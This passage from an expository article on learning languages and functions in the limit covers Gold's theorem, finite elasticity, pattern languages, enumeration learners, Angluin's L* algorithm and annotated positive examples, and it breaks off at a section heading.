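Many learnable classes do not have finite thickness. In the class of all languages with exactly two strings, for example, each string belongs to infinitely many languages. In 1989 Keith Wright introduced a weaker condition, *finite elasticity*, which this class satisfies. A class lacks finite elasticity if there are infinite sequences of strings w₀, w₁, w₂, … and of languages L₁, L₂, L₃, … in the class such that each Lₙ contains all the strings before wₙ but not wₙ. A teacher could then give examples forever, with each new one after the first ruling out a language in the class that fitted all the earlier ones. This cannot go on forever with two-string languages, because none of them contains three different strings.

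| Class | Finite thickness | Finite elasticity | Learnable from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of k, for every k | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All languages with exactly two strings | No | Yes | Yes |
| All finite languages | No | No | Yes |
| ℕ and every set {1, …, n} | No | No | No |

Both conditions guarantee learnability, but neither is necessary, since the class of all finite languages is learnable and meets neither. An advantage of finite elasticity is that it is preserved under some ways of combining languages. Wright proved that if a class has finite elasticity, so does the class of all unions of at most k of its languages, for any fixed k. A learner can therefore identify every set of the form "the numbers divisible by p or by q".

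Without a fixed limit on the number of languages in each union, the class of unions may not be learnable from positive examples. Lange and colleagues give the example of the class made up of every one-string language and the language of all strings. It has finite thickness, because each string belongs to exactly two of its languages. But the unions of finitely many of its languages include every finite language and an infinite one, so they form a superfinite class.

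### Pattern languages

Angluin introduced pattern languages, the best-known application of these ideas, in 1979. A *pattern* is a string of letters and variables, such as axbx, where a and b are letters and x is a variable. Its language contains every string you can get by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same replacement wherever that variable occurs. Replacing x with a gives aaba, and replacing it with ab gives aabbab.

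Pattern languages can be quite complicated. As *Extending Shinohara's Algorithm for Computing Descriptive (Angluin-Style) Patterns to Subsequence Patterns* (2022) points out, even the language of the pattern xx, which contains every non-empty string written twice in a row, is neither regular nor context-free. But no finite language with more than one string is a pattern language, so Gold's theorem about superfinite classes does not apply to the class of pattern languages.

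The class has finite thickness because a pattern is never longer than the strings it produces. A string of length n can come only from patterns with at most n symbols, and there are finitely many of these if we ignore variable names. The string ab, for instance, fits only the patterns x, xy, ax, xb and ab.

Lange and Rolf Wiehagen designed a simple learner for this class. It remembers only its latest guess, and its first guess is the first example. It ignores any later example that is longer than the current guess, and a shorter example becomes the new guess. If the two have the same length, the learner compares them position by position. It keeps the symbols that agree and puts a variable wherever they differ, using the same variable for positions with the same pair of differing symbols. With the target axbx, a run might go as follows.

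| Example | What the learner does | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| aabbab | Takes the first example | aabbab |
| aaba | Replaces the guess with the shorter string | aaba |
| abbb | Finds a and b in both the second and fourth positions | axbx |
| ababba | Ignores the longer string | axbx |

The learner relies on the shortest strings in the language, which come from replacing each variable with a single letter. Its guess need not fit all the examples so far. After the second step, for example, it guesses a language that contains only aaba, although it has already seen aabbab.

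Checking each guess against every example could take a very long time. *An Analysis of Decision Problems for Relational Pattern Languages under Various Constraints* (2026) reports that deciding whether a string fits a pattern is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Lange and Wiehagen's learner avoids this problem by not checking its guesses. Angluin's original learner is efficient only if every problem in NP has a fast solution, which most computer scientists doubt.

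### How small changes destroy learnability

If variables in pattern languages can be replaced with the empty string, then the string ab fits abx, abxx, abxxx and infinitely many other patterns, so the class no longer has finite thickness. Daniel Reidenbach proved that no learner identifies this class when the alphabet has two, three or four letters.

Mousawi and Zilles (2026), in *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data*, found a similar result for patterns in which the replacements for a variable need only have the same length, and variables may again be replaced by the empty string. This class is learnable over alphabets of three or more letters, but not over two-letter alphabets. With two letters, a learner can still identify the patterns whose variables form at most two unbroken blocks, but not those with exactly three.

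Mousawi and Zilles's proof uses the pattern x₁aax₁x₂x₂bx₃, whose language has no tell-tale. They construct a growing chain of smaller languages in the class that together contain all the strings of this language, so any finite set of those strings lies in some language in the chain. The chain works because the same string can fit two patterns. For example, aaabb fits the original pattern if x₁ and x₃ are empty and the two copies of x₂ become a and b. It also fits y₁aay₁by₃, the pattern for the smallest language in the chain, if the two copies of y₁ become a and b and y₃ is empty.

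Adding one language can also make a learnable class unlearnable. In the earlier class of sets that each lack one positive integer, no set contains another, so any single member of a set is a tell-tale for it. Adding ℕ makes the class unlearnable, as the previous section showed for a version built from all the integers. ℕ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of positive integers leaves out some number i, and the set that lacks only i contains that finite set. Kalavasis and colleagues use the enlarged class as an example of one that fails Angluin's condition.

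When one new language does this, the language without a tell-tale is always the new one. If the new language is a proper subset of a language L already in the class, we can extend L's tell-tale with one string that is in L but not in the new language. Adding a single finite language is therefore harmless for an unrestricted learner, because a finite language is its own tell-tale. Adding infinitely many finite languages may not be harmless, because each may require another string in L's tell-tale, which has to remain finite.

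## Why rich classes of programs cannot be identified exactly

A program can express any rule that is precise enough for a computer to follow. Whether a learner can identify a program from examples depends on the kind of program. Some programs accept or reject each input, as a spelling checker does. If the learner sees only accepted inputs, Gold's theorem applies to almost any programming language, and no learner, computable or not, can identify every such program.

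Other programs, such as one that squares numbers, compute one output for each input. Gold's theorem does not apply to them, because an example that shows the right output also rules out every other output for that input. The halting problem, which no program can solve, still limits learners, but only those that are themselves programs.

### Programs that list cases

The regular languages, which text editors and search tools describe with a notation called *regular expressions*, form a superfinite class. The expression `ab|ba|aab` matches exactly the strings ab, ba and aab, because the bar means "or", and an expression of the same form can list any finite set of strings. The expression `(ab)+` matches every string made of one or more copies of ab, so it describes an infinite set.

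The same argument works for an ordinary programming language such as Python. Consider these two programs:

```
def accepts(x): return x in {2, 3, 5}

def accepts(x): return x > 0
```

Suppose one program accepts only 2, 3 and 5, and another accepts every positive number. A programmer could replace the numbers in the first program with any other finite list. The sets of inputs that programs in a language can accept form a superfinite class if they include every finite set and at least one infinite set.

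A program that lists exactly the examples so far always fits them as well as the program that accepts every positive number. This problem arises even though neither program contains a loop and a learner could check either one against any example instantly.

Taking away the ability to list arbitrary cases may not help. Suppose we remove the bar from regular expressions but keep repetition, so that `a{1,3}` accepts one to three a's and `a+` accepts one or more. The expressions `a{1,1}`, `a{1,2}`, `a{1,3}` and so on, together with `a+`, still describe the sets {1, …, n} and ℕ, with each number written as that many a's, so this restricted notation is still too rich to be identified exactly.

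Requiring every program to accept infinitely many inputs doesn't help either, because a growing chain can consist entirely of infinite languages. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) describes the classes to which Gold's negative result doesn't apply as much more restricted than the regular languages.

Angluin's patterns are one notation whose languages can be identified from positive examples. Limiting the length of the program also helps, because it leaves finitely many programs and so gives the class finite thickness. But the learner's designer has to know the limit in advance. Without a limit, there is always a program long enough to list all the examples seen so far.

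### One output for each input

Now suppose the target is a function f that gives exactly one output for every input, and the learner sees positive examples such as f(3) = 9. Because f(3) has only one value, this example also rules out 8, 10 and every other number, so the learner gets negative information without anyone labelling a mistake.

In Gold's terms, each example is a pair, such as (3, 9), and a function is the set of all its pairs. If f and g are different functions, they differ at some input x, so only f's set contains (x, f(x)) and only g's set contains (x, g(x)). Neither set contains the other, so a wrong guess can never contain the correct set and extra pairs, which is the error that causes the trouble in Gold's theorem. If the correct function is f and the learner guesses g, the example (x, f(x)) will eventually appear and contradict the guess. Any single pair from a function's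 set is a tell-tale for that function, in the sense of the previous section.

This argument requires the function to be *total*, meaning it has an output for every input, and requires the examples to eventually cover every input. A program that accepts or rejects inputs can also count as a function with outputs 1 and 0, but then the examples must include the rejected inputs, which makes them a labelled presentation instead of a text.

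### Guessing the first program that fits

Gold's method for learning functions is *identification by enumeration*, in which the learner goes through a fixed list of functions and always guesses the first one that fits the examples so far. Suppose the list begins with 0, x, 3x and x², and the target is x².

| Step | Example | Newly ruled out | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f(0) = 0 | None | 0 |
| 2 | f(3) = 9 | 0 and x | 3x |
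| 3 | f(1) = 1 | 3x | x² |
| 4 | f(2) = 4 | None | x² |

The method works for any list of total functions that contains the target. Only finitely many functions come before the target, and each differs from it at some input. Once all those inputs have appeared, the learner has rejected every earlier function. It never rejects the target, so it keeps the target as its guess from then on.

A program can follow this method only if it can compute the values of the functions on the list. Call a class *listable* if all its members appear on a list f₀, f₁, f₂, … for which a single program, given any i and x, always halts with the value fᵢ(x). Gold showed that for each listable class of total functions, some computable learner identifies every function in the class. The functions computed by primitive recursive programs form one such class, because a computer can list these programs and they always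 halt.

Identification by enumeration can be slow, since the learner may have to change its guess almost a million times if the target is the millionth function on the list. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes a much faster method for predicting values, which Janis Barzdin and Rusins Freivalds invented for functions whose outputs are all 0 or 1. The predictor takes a finite block of the list, finds the functions in it that fit the data so far, and predicts the value that most of them give. Each error rules out at least half of those functions. When none is left, the predictor moves to the next block, which is far larger. If the target is the nth function, the predictor makes at most about 4 log₂ n errors, or about 80 for the millionth function.

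Barzdin and Freivalds also proved that a class of total computable functions is listable if and only if a single computable time limit t covers it, meaning that every function in the class has a program that finishes within t(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs n. Given t, a computer can list every program together with an allowance for finitely many slow inputs. It stops any run that takes too long and returns 0 instead, so every entry on the list halts on every input.

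A computable learner can identify all the functions that programs compute within any time limit that a program can calculate, even an enormous one such as 2ⁿ steps on input n. So if no computable learner can identify a class of total functions, then for each computable time limit the class must contain a function whose programs all exceed that limit on infinitely many inputs. By contrast, no learner can identify all the programs that list cases, even though these programs run very quickly.

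### Why no program can learn every total computable function

The class of all total computable functions is not listable. Suppose it were, with the list f₀, f₁, f₂, …, and let g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1. Then g is total and computable, so it should be on the list. But g differs from every fₓ at input x, so it is not on the list.

This prevents a learner from using identification by enumeration on the whole class, but another method might still work, because a class can be learnable without being listable. Suppose we number all programs, and call a function *self-describing* if its value at 0 is the number of a program that computes it. A learner can identify every self-describing function by reading f(0) and guessing that program. Yet the class of self-describing functions is not listable. Since a program can be built to use its own number, any total computable function h has a self-describing version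 with the values i, h(0), h(1), h(2), …, where i is the number of a program for that version. If the self-describing functions could be listed, deleting the first value of each would give a list of all total computable functions, which is impossible.

So we need an argument that covers every computable learner. We can assume the learner receives the values in the order f(0), f(1), f(2), …. Zeugmann and Zilles explain that the order doesn't affect which classes are learnable here, because a learner that receives the values out of order can use only those before the first gap. The learner must also produce a guess after any finite list of values, since every such list is the beginning of some total computable function.

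Say that a sample *freezes* the learner if no further values, whatever they are, would make it change its guess.

Suppose that after some sample the learner never changes its guess, whatever data follow. The function that continues the sample with 0s forever and the function that continues it with 1s forever are both total and computable. The learner makes the same guess for both, but one program cannot compute two different functions, so the learner fails to identify at least one of them.

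Suppose instead that any sample can be extended with further values that make the learner change its guess. A program can find such values by trying every finite continuation in turn and running the learner on each. It adds the continuation it finds to the sample, then searches for another that changes the guess again, and so on forever. Every search ends and adds at least one value, so the program computes a total function. The learner changes its guess infinitely often on this function and never identifies it.

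Either way, the learner fails on some total computable function. Schubert's *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (1974) lists this among the main results of Gold's work on limiting recursion, and Papazov and Flammarion's *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) cites it as Theorem I.5 of his 1967 article. According to Zeugmann and Zilles, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had informally anticipated several early results in the field. Schubert credits Gold and Putnam with working out exactly which yes-or-no questions a program can settle by guessing in the limit.

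### What the learner lacks

In the proof, only the search for changes of guess requires the learner to be computable. If the learner were not computable, no program could carry out this search. The resulting function might then not be computable, and so might not be a possible target.

An uncomputable learner can identify every total computable function. It applies identification by enumeration to a list of all programs, rejecting any program that gives a wrong output or never halts on an input seen so far. The examples therefore contain enough information to identify the target.

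A computable learner cannot follow this method, because it cannot always find out whether a program will halt. Suppose the program it currently guesses has fitted every earlier example but is still running on the newest input. The learner will wait forever if the program never halts, but if it moves on to another program, it may abandon a correct guess that was merely slow. Zeugmann and Zilles use this dilemma to explain why information about running times should help.

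A learner that could determine whether any given program halts on any given input could identify any total computable function. Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum proved that identifying these functions is, in a precise sense, strictly easier than solving the halting problem. For programs that may fail to halt on some inputs, the corresponding problem is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

A much smaller hint is also enough. With the programs numbered as before, the learner is given a number s that is at least as large as the number of some program for the target. It starts with programs 0 to s and removes any that it finds giving a wrong output. Its guess is a new program that runs all the remaining ones side by side and returns the first output any of them produces. At least one of the remaining programs is correct, so the combined program always halts. Only finitely many programs can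 be removed, so the guess eventually stops changing, and by then the combined program gives only correct outputs. With this hint, a single computable learner identifies every total computable function, though it may never learn which of the remaining programs is correct.

Schubert considers another way around the limit, in which an ever-growing community of learners works on the same target. Learner number n looks only at the examples for inputs 0 to n. It runs programs for longer and longer, and guesses the shortest one it has seen give the right outputs for all those inputs. Each learner eventually settles on a guess, because it has only finitely many outputs to match. All but finitely many learners settle on a shortest program for the target, because their inputs are enough to rule out every shorter program. But no learner can determine whether it is one of those that are right.

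### Rules that allow several outputs

Many rules permit more than one answer. If the rule is "give a divisor of the input that is greater than 1", then 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 are all acceptable for the input 12. The example 12 → 3 does not rule out 4, as it would if the rule allowed only one output per input. The example also fits the narrower rule "give a prime divisor of the input". If the narrower rule is the target and the learner guesses the wider one, no example will contradict the guess.

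A learner could still distinguish these two rules, because an answer such as 4 would eventually appear if the wider rule were the target. But Gold's theorem applies in full to richer classes of rules, even when there are only two possible outputs. Suppose that "yes" is acceptable for every input, and that "no" is also acceptable for the inputs in some set S. To identify the rule, the learner has to identify S from positive examples. If S may be any finite set or the set of all inputs, no learner, computable or not, can do this.

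The difficulty arises because the learner does not know how many outputs are acceptable for each input. If every rule in the class allows exactly two outputs for every input, no rule's set of input-output pairs can be strictly contained in another's, so every wrong guess lacks some pair that will eventually appear. If a program can also list the rules and check whether each one allows a given output, identification by enumeration works as before.

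Programs that do not always halt cause a similar problem. A program might return 0 for the inputs from 1 to n and run forever on all larger ones. If the learner sees examples only for inputs on which the program halts, they all also fit the program that returns 0 for every positive number. To identify the function exactly, the learner would have to find out where it is undefined, which is the same task as identifying an accept-or-reject rule from accepted inputs.

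### Settling on a program or on a behaviour

Gold required the learner to settle on one correct program. Under a weaker standard, which John Case and Carl Smith named *behaviourally correct* learning, the learner may keep switching between correct programs forever.

This weaker standard makes more classes learnable. One example is the class of total functions f for which all but finitely many values are numbers of programs that compute f. A learner that always guesses the program numbered by the latest value will be right from some point on, although its guesses may all be different. No computable learner can settle on a single correct program for each function in this class.

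The extra freedom helps only if the learner can guess infinitely many different programs for a single target. Barzdin and Karlis Podnieks proved that if some learner is behaviourally correct on a class and makes only finitely many different guesses for each target, then the class is learnable by Gold's standard.

Requiring instead that every guess fit all the values seen so far makes some learnable classes unlearnable. For any learner that always halts and whose guesses fit the values it receives, we can build a self-describing function that the learner cannot identify. The function's value at 0 is the number of its own program. Each later value is 0 if this would make the learner change its guess, and 1 otherwise. The learner's current guess cannot fit both 0 and 1 as the next value, so at least one of them would force a change. The learner therefore changes its guess at every step and never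 settles on a program, although guessing program number f(0) would have been correct from the start.

### Two learnable classes with an unlearnable union

Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum proved in 1975 that the union of two learnable classes of functions need not be learnable by a program. One such pair consists of the self-describing functions and the functions that are 0 from some point on. A learner can identify every function in the second class by guessing that all values after those seen so far are 0.

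If the first value is 17, a learner for the union has to decide whether program 17 computes the target. It does if the target is self-describing, but 17 may just be the first value of a function that soon becomes 0 for ever. The learner can run program 17 and compare its outputs with the examples, but if the program has not halted on some input, the learner cannot be sure whether it ever will.

Barzdin proved that no computable learner can handle this union even by the behaviourally correct standard. The proof builds a function f against any given learner:

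1. Let f(0) be the number of the program that carries out this construction.
2. Consider what would happen if the values so far continued with no 0s, one 0, two 0s and so on. For each possibility, run the learner's guess on the next input, and search until one of these guesses produces an output y.
3. Continue f with the corresponding number of 0s, and then with the value y + 1. Go back to step 2.

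Suppose the learner could identify both classes. Then every search would end, because the values so far, followed by 0s forever, form a function that the learner must eventually guess correctly. So f would be total, and its first value would make it self-describing. But in every round, one of the learner's guesses gives y where f has y + 1, so the learner would make infinitely many wrong guesses about a function it was supposed to identify.

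The class of all total computable functions contains both of these classes, so no computable learner can be behaviourally correct on it. An uncomputable learner can identify every total computable function, and therefore the union. By contrast, no learner, computable or not, can identify the class made up of ℕ and the sets {1, …, n}, even though it is also the union of two learnable classes.

Smith also studied teams of learners in which only one member has to succeed. A team of two can identify the union above. Leonard Pitt later proved that the classes a team of n learners can identify are exactly those that one learner making random choices can identify with probability 1/n. If such a learner can identify a class with probability greater than 1/2, a learner that makes no random choices can identify it too. Larger teams can always identify more classes than smaller ones, so no finite team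 can identify every total computable function.

### Learners that may make errors

We could also let the final program be wrong about a few inputs. Case and Smith proved that each additional error allowed makes more classes learnable. Allowing any finite number of errors makes still more classes learnable, but behaviourally correct learning without errors can learn even more. A learner that settles on a program with finitely many errors can be made behaviourally correct by attaching a table of all the examples so far to each guess. The table eventually corrects every error, but the guesses never stop changing because the table keeps growing.

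If a learner may keep switching programs forever, and each program may be wrong on finitely many inputs, the learner can identify every total computable function. Leo Harrington proved this, and Case and Smith published his result in *Comparison of identification criteria for machine inductive inference* (1983). After n examples, one such learner guesses a program that works as follows. Given an input x, it runs the programs numbered from 0 to n for x steps on each input seen so far, finds the first that gives all the right outputs in that time, and returns that program's output for x. If none does, it returns 0.

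Let e be the number of the first program that computes the target. Once there are enough examples, every program numbered below e fails on some input in the sample, either by giving a wrong output or by never halting. For large enough x, program e reproduces the whole sample within x steps. From some point on, every guess therefore gives the same output as program e on all but finitely many inputs.

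A learner can meet Harrington's standard and still be no use for predicting what comes next. The standard requires every late guess to be right about all but finitely many inputs, but it doesn't limit the number of errors, and these can always be about inputs that the learner has not yet seen. For any computable learner, there is a total computable function for which infinitely many of the learner's guesses fail on the next input. To find one, we can repeat Barzdin's construction with any first value. If some search never ends, we let the values continue with 0s for ever, and every guess from then on gives no output for the next input. If every search ends, infinitely many guesses give a wrong output for the next input.

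### Seeing running times and execution steps

Papazov and Flammarion studied how much a learner gains from seeing some information about a program's computation as well as its result. They also relaxed the standard of success. The examples may come from a subset of the possible inputs, and the learner's program has to be correct only on inputs in that subset for which the target program halts. This removes the problem with programs that do not always halt, because a guess is no longer wrong if it gives an output where the target gives none.

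Inputs and outputs are enough if the learner knows a suitable family of time limits. For example, a learner can identify all functions that programs compute in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. The learner need not know the power, because it can go through pairs of a program and a number c, run the program for at most c·nᶜ steps on inputs of length n, and reject the pair if the program has not finished with the right output. The halting problem does not arise because every test ends.

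For total functions, this result follows from Barzdin and Freivalds's theorem, since a computable limit such as 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial. Papazov and Flammarion extend it to programs that halt on only some inputs and to examples from a restricted source. Their method also covers larger classes, including the functions computable in exponential time.

If the class has no time limit, the learner can use a rough time limit for each example. Papazov and Flammarion imagine a robot that types an input into a terminal and measures how many seconds the answer takes to appear. The robot does not know how many steps the machine performs per second, but the number of steps is at most some constant multiple of the measured time. The learner can again go through pairs of a program and a constant c, rejecting a pair if the program takes more steps than c times the number of seconds measured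 or gives a wrong output. Some pair passes every test, and the learner eventually settles on one that does.

With this information, a computable learner succeeds on every function that a Turing machine can compute, including those that are undefined for some inputs. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on an endless tape.) To extend the result to other machines, Papazov and Flammarion assume that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computer with a slowdown within known bounds.

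The learner may also see which symbol a Turing machine reads at each step, which symbol it writes and which way it moves, but not the machine's internal state. Papazov and Flammarion compare this to a student who watches a teacher work at a blackboard without seeing what goes on in the teacher's brain. The machine's table of instructions is a finite-state device that turns the sequence of symbols read into a sequence of actions. Identification by enumeration can learn such a device from its inputs and outputs, and can therefore learn the program.

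These methods are far too slow to use. The number of Turing machines with n states grows faster than exponentially in n, and the learner may have to reject all the smaller machines before it reaches the right one. To study whether well-chosen examples help, Papazov and Flammarion consider *characteristic sets*. A characteristic set for a program is a finite set of inputs that leads the learner to a correct guess, whatever further examples accompany it. They prove that no learner for all Turing machines has characteristic sets whose total length stays within a computable bound, even if the learner sees every step of the computation. The same is true for machines that run in linear time, so the difficulty remains even when the programs are fast.

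The proof relies on the halting problem. For any program k, it uses two machines that each run k for as many steps as the input has symbols. The first machine always returns 0. The second returns 1 if k has halted by then and 0 if it has not. If k halts after a million steps, the two machines behave identically on all inputs shorter than a million symbols, so at least one of their characteristic sets must contain an input of at least a million symbols. A computable bound on the length of these sets would therefore limit how many steps of k we had to run to find out whether it ever halts.

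A teacher who knows the program exactly may thus be unable to calculate which examples would be enough to teach it. Still, some demonstrations are much more helpful than others. Papazov and Flammarion also describe a faster learner, which builds a tree of the observed steps and repeatedly merges the two states whose later behaviour matches most closely. It cannot identify every finite-state device, but for every total computable function, there is some Turing machine whose steps allow this learner to identify the function from a polynomial number of examples.

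## What negative examples, questions and traces add

In Gold's proof, a learner that settles on ℕ fails when the adversary stops introducing new numbers, because nothing in the text shows that any number is missing from the target. A labelled presentation does show this. If the target is {1, …, 101}, 102 must eventually appear with the label "out".

One such label is enough for the class made up of ℕ and the sets {1, …, n}. The learner guesses ℕ until it sees a number labelled "out". After that, it guesses {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number labelled "in" so far. If the target is ℕ, no "out" label ever appears and the first guess is right. If the target is {1, …, n}, then n and some larger number eventually appear, and once both have appeared the guess is right from then on.

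A richer class may require more negative examples, but any one target requires only finitely many. Suppose the learner uses identification by enumeration and the target is tenth on its list. Positive examples eventually rule out any of the first nine languages that lack a string in the target. Each of the others contains the whole target and at least one extra string, so a single negative example can rule it out. Nine well-chosen negative examples are therefore always enough.

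To choose the negative examples, a teacher would have to know both the target and the order of the learner's list. A labelled presentation avoids this choice by including every string, but somebody has to label them all. Even a two-letter alphabet gives more than two million strings of up to 20 letters.

### Gold's comparison of presentations

An unrestricted learner given labelled presentations can identify any class whose languages can be put in a list. Identification by enumeration works here as it does for functions, because any two distinct languages differ on the label of at least one string. The list is necessary because there are only countably many finite samples, so a learner has at most countably many different guesses. The set of all languages is too large to list, so no learner can identify all of them.

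A computable learner can do less. As Shafer points out, labelled examples of a language are examples of a function that is 1 on strings in the language and 0 on all others, so the previous section's results about functions apply. A program can identify all the languages with primitive recursive testers. It cannot identify all the decidable languages, because the proof that no program can identify every total computable function also works for functions whose only values are 0 and 1.

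Gold set out what computable learners can identify from each kind of presentation:

| Class | Any text | Labelled presentation | Text in a primitive recursive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finite languages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All finite languages and one infinite language | No | Yes | Yes |
| Regular | No | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free | No | Yes | Yes |
| Context-sensitive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Languages with a primitive recursive tester | No | Yes | Yes |
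| Decidable | No | No | Yes |
| Languages with a generator | No | No | Yes |

Context-sensitive grammars have rules that can depend on neighbouring symbols but never shorten a string. Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, highlights the difference between the first two columns. The context-sensitive languages are learnable with labels, but even the regular languages are not learnable from text.

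### Examples in a predictable order

The last column is surprising because it covers the largest classes without any negative examples. The learner searches through the primitive recursive programs for one that prints the examples in the order they appeared (see the section on Gold's proof). The program it settles on also generates the target, since it prints every member and nothing else.

Gold's adversary can defeat this learner only with a text that is not primitive recursive. The adversary must track the learner's guesses to know when to introduce the next number. If a primitive recursive program could do that and print the resulting text, the learner would eventually find that program, or an earlier one with the same output, and stop changing its guess.

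The learner's success also depends on its guesses being generators rather than testers. Suppose the teacher's program has so far printed only 1, 2 and 3. The learner may have found the right program and still be unable to tell whether it will ever print 4. A correct tester would have to decide whether 4 is ever printed, and no general method can do that for every program.

Heinz (2012), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, argues that people interpreting results like Gold's have largely overlooked how much it matters whether the order of examples is computable. He distinguishes two conditions. The first is that each text, or sequence of examples, has a program that generates it. The second is that a single program can list all of those programs. The proof of Gold's theorem showed that the first condition alone does not help a computable learner. Primitive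 recursive texts satisfy both conditions.

This kind of help requires no labels, but the teacher must let a program fix the order of the examples. If the teacher tossed a coin before each example to decide what to show next, almost certainly no program would print the resulting list, and the learner would reject one program after another forever.

### Asking instead of waiting

Gold also considered a learner that chooses a string and asks whether it belongs to the target. He proved that such a learner can identify exactly the classes learnable from labelled presentations. A learner that cannot ask about a string, such as abab, can wait until the string appears with its label and then continue as if it had asked. Conversely, a learner that can ask can produce a labelled presentation by asking about every string in turn.

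This equivalence does not account for learning time. Good questions can make learning much faster, but asking about one string at a time is sometimes still slow. Suppose the target language contains just one string, 20 letters long, with each letter either a or b. Each "no" rules out only one candidate, so the learner may have to ask more than a million questions.

In 1987 Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that identifies any regular language and uses a second kind of question. The learner can propose a complete guess, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a string on which the guess and the target disagree. When the target is the single 20-letter string, the learner first guesses the empty language, and the only possible counterexample is that string.

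The learner's guesses are *finite automata*, machines that read a string one letter at a time and move between a fixed number of states, some of which are accepting. The learner works out the states by comparing beginnings of strings. If adding the same ending to two beginnings gives one string in the language and one outside it, those beginnings must lead to different states. Until the learner finds such an ending, it treats the two beginnings as leading to the same state.

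Suppose the target is the set of strings of a's whose length is a multiple of three, including the empty string.

1. The learner asks about the empty string (in), a (out) and aa (out). The beginnings a and aa look alike, so it guesses a two-state automaton that accepts only the empty string.
2. The teacher rejects this guess and gives the counterexample aaa, which is in the target.
3. The learner now sees that a and aa differ, because adding one more a gives aa, which is out, in one case and aaa, which is in, in the other. It asks about aaaa and aaaaa, which are both out, and compares the beginnings again.

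| Beginning | With nothing added | With a added |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | In | Out |
| a | Out | Out |
| aa | Out | In |
| aaa | In | Out |

The row for aaa matches the row for the empty string, so after three a's the automaton should return to its starting state. The learner guesses this three-state automaton, and the teacher confirms it. The run took five questions about strings and two about complete guesses.

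If the smallest automaton for the target has n states, the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses. The number of questions it asks is bounded by a polynomial in the alphabet size, the length of the longest counterexample and n. Unlike Gold's learners, this one is told when its guess is correct.

The teacher has to compare an entire automaton with the target and find a mistake if there is one. That is much harder than judging single strings, as people do when they rate a language model's answers. With a teacher who can check complete guesses, a learner could identify any listable class by proposing its languages one by one until the teacher accepted one. Angluin's contribution was to keep the number of questions small. A teacher who only tests the guess on some strings is easier to find, but the learner's final guess is then no longer guaranteed to be correct.

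### Positive examples with computational traces

Several papers from 2026 use only positive examples but add information to each one. Charikar and colleagues compare this to source code with comments or mathematics with step-by-step proofs, both of which can be easier to learn from than the code or mathematics alone.

Charikar and colleagues describe work by Peng and colleagues (2026) in which the learner sees each accepted string together with a full record of how a machine processed it. For a finite automaton, the record is the sequence of states. For a Turing machine, it also includes the tape contents and the reading head's position at every step. With these records, a learner can identify the languages of finite automata, deterministic pushdown automata (which add a stack as memory) and Turing machines.

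This works for finite automata because the learner can always guess the automaton made up of the moves it has seen. Every move used in accepting a string eventually appears, and there are finitely many moves, so the guess stops changing. Suppose the target is {a, aa} and its automaton has states 0, 1 and 2 in a row. The record for aa is 0, 1, 2. An automaton for all strings of one or more a's might instead give 0, 1, 1, where the repeated state shows a loop that makes the language infinite.

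Peng and colleagues also allow some errors in the records, and how many a learner can tolerate depends on the kind of machine. Supplying the records requires access to the machine that recognises the language, and a record can be much longer than the string it accompanies.

Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) use annotations that describe the language more directly. They mark whether each beginning of an accepted string is itself in the language and which letters could come next in some accepted string. This is enough to identify the smallest automaton for any regular language, but learning from it remains computationally intractable. With an alphabet of k letters, each annotation takes k + 1 bits, so there are 2ᵏ⁺¹ possible annotations.

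### A few colours are enough

For an alphabet of k letters, Charikar and colleagues showed that k + 1 possible annotations, which they call colours, are enough for any class whose languages can be listed, whether or not machines recognise them. If the beginning of a string is in the language or can be extended to a string that is, its colour is the number of letters that can come next, plus one if the beginning is itself in the language.

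With the one-letter alphabet again, if the target is {a, aa, aaa}, the string aaa comes with the colours 1, 2, 2, 1, starting with the colour of the empty beginning. If the target is the set of all strings of one or more a's, the same string comes with 1, 2, 2, 2. The last colour is lower for the finite language because nothing can follow aaa in it. The coloured string therefore fits only one of the two languages, although aaa belongs to both.

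The general proof is similar. Suppose the learner guesses L′, the target L is a proper subset of L′, and z is a string in L′ but not in L. If z is the beginning of a longer string in L, then z has a higher colour for L′, because z belongs only to L′. Otherwise, consider the longest prefix of z that is or begins a string in L. The next letter of z can follow this prefix in L′ but not in L, so the prefix has a higher colour for L′. Either way, some member of L arrives with colours that contradict the guess L′. The learner can therefore identify the target without tell-tales by guessing the first language on its list that fits both the strings and their colours.

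A simpler scheme marks only whether each prefix of an example string is itself in the language. It works if every string outside a language can be extended to one inside it. The class of all languages that lack only finitely many strings meets this condition, but no learner can identify this class from unmarked positive examples, even if allowed a fixed number of guesses at once.

The simpler scheme fails for the class that contains the language of all strings of 0s and 1s and, for each i, the language of strings that do not start with i ones. Every beginning of a member string is also a member, so all the marks are the same and Gold's adversary wins as before. The counting scheme succeeds on this class. For example, the beginning 11 has colour 2 in the language of strings that do not start with 111, because only 0 can follow it, but colour 3 in the language of all strings, because 0 or 1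 can follow it.

For regular languages that are all infinite, a different scheme needs only two colours, whatever the alphabet. If an adversary may change up to ℓ colours in each trace, and the learner knows ℓ, the traces for the target and for a larger language must differ in more than 2ℓ places on some example. Otherwise, ℓ errors in each could make them identical. Charikar and colleagues achieve this for infinite languages, but with a two-letter alphabet their construction uses 64 colours instead of 3 when ℓ is 1, and 256 when ℓ is 2.

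An annotator who has a finite automaton for the target can colour its states once and read every trace from them. Without an automaton, the annotator needs another way to know which continuations the target allows. The theorem guarantees that helpful annotations exist, but ordinary code comments may not have the properties the proof uses.

### One bit per example

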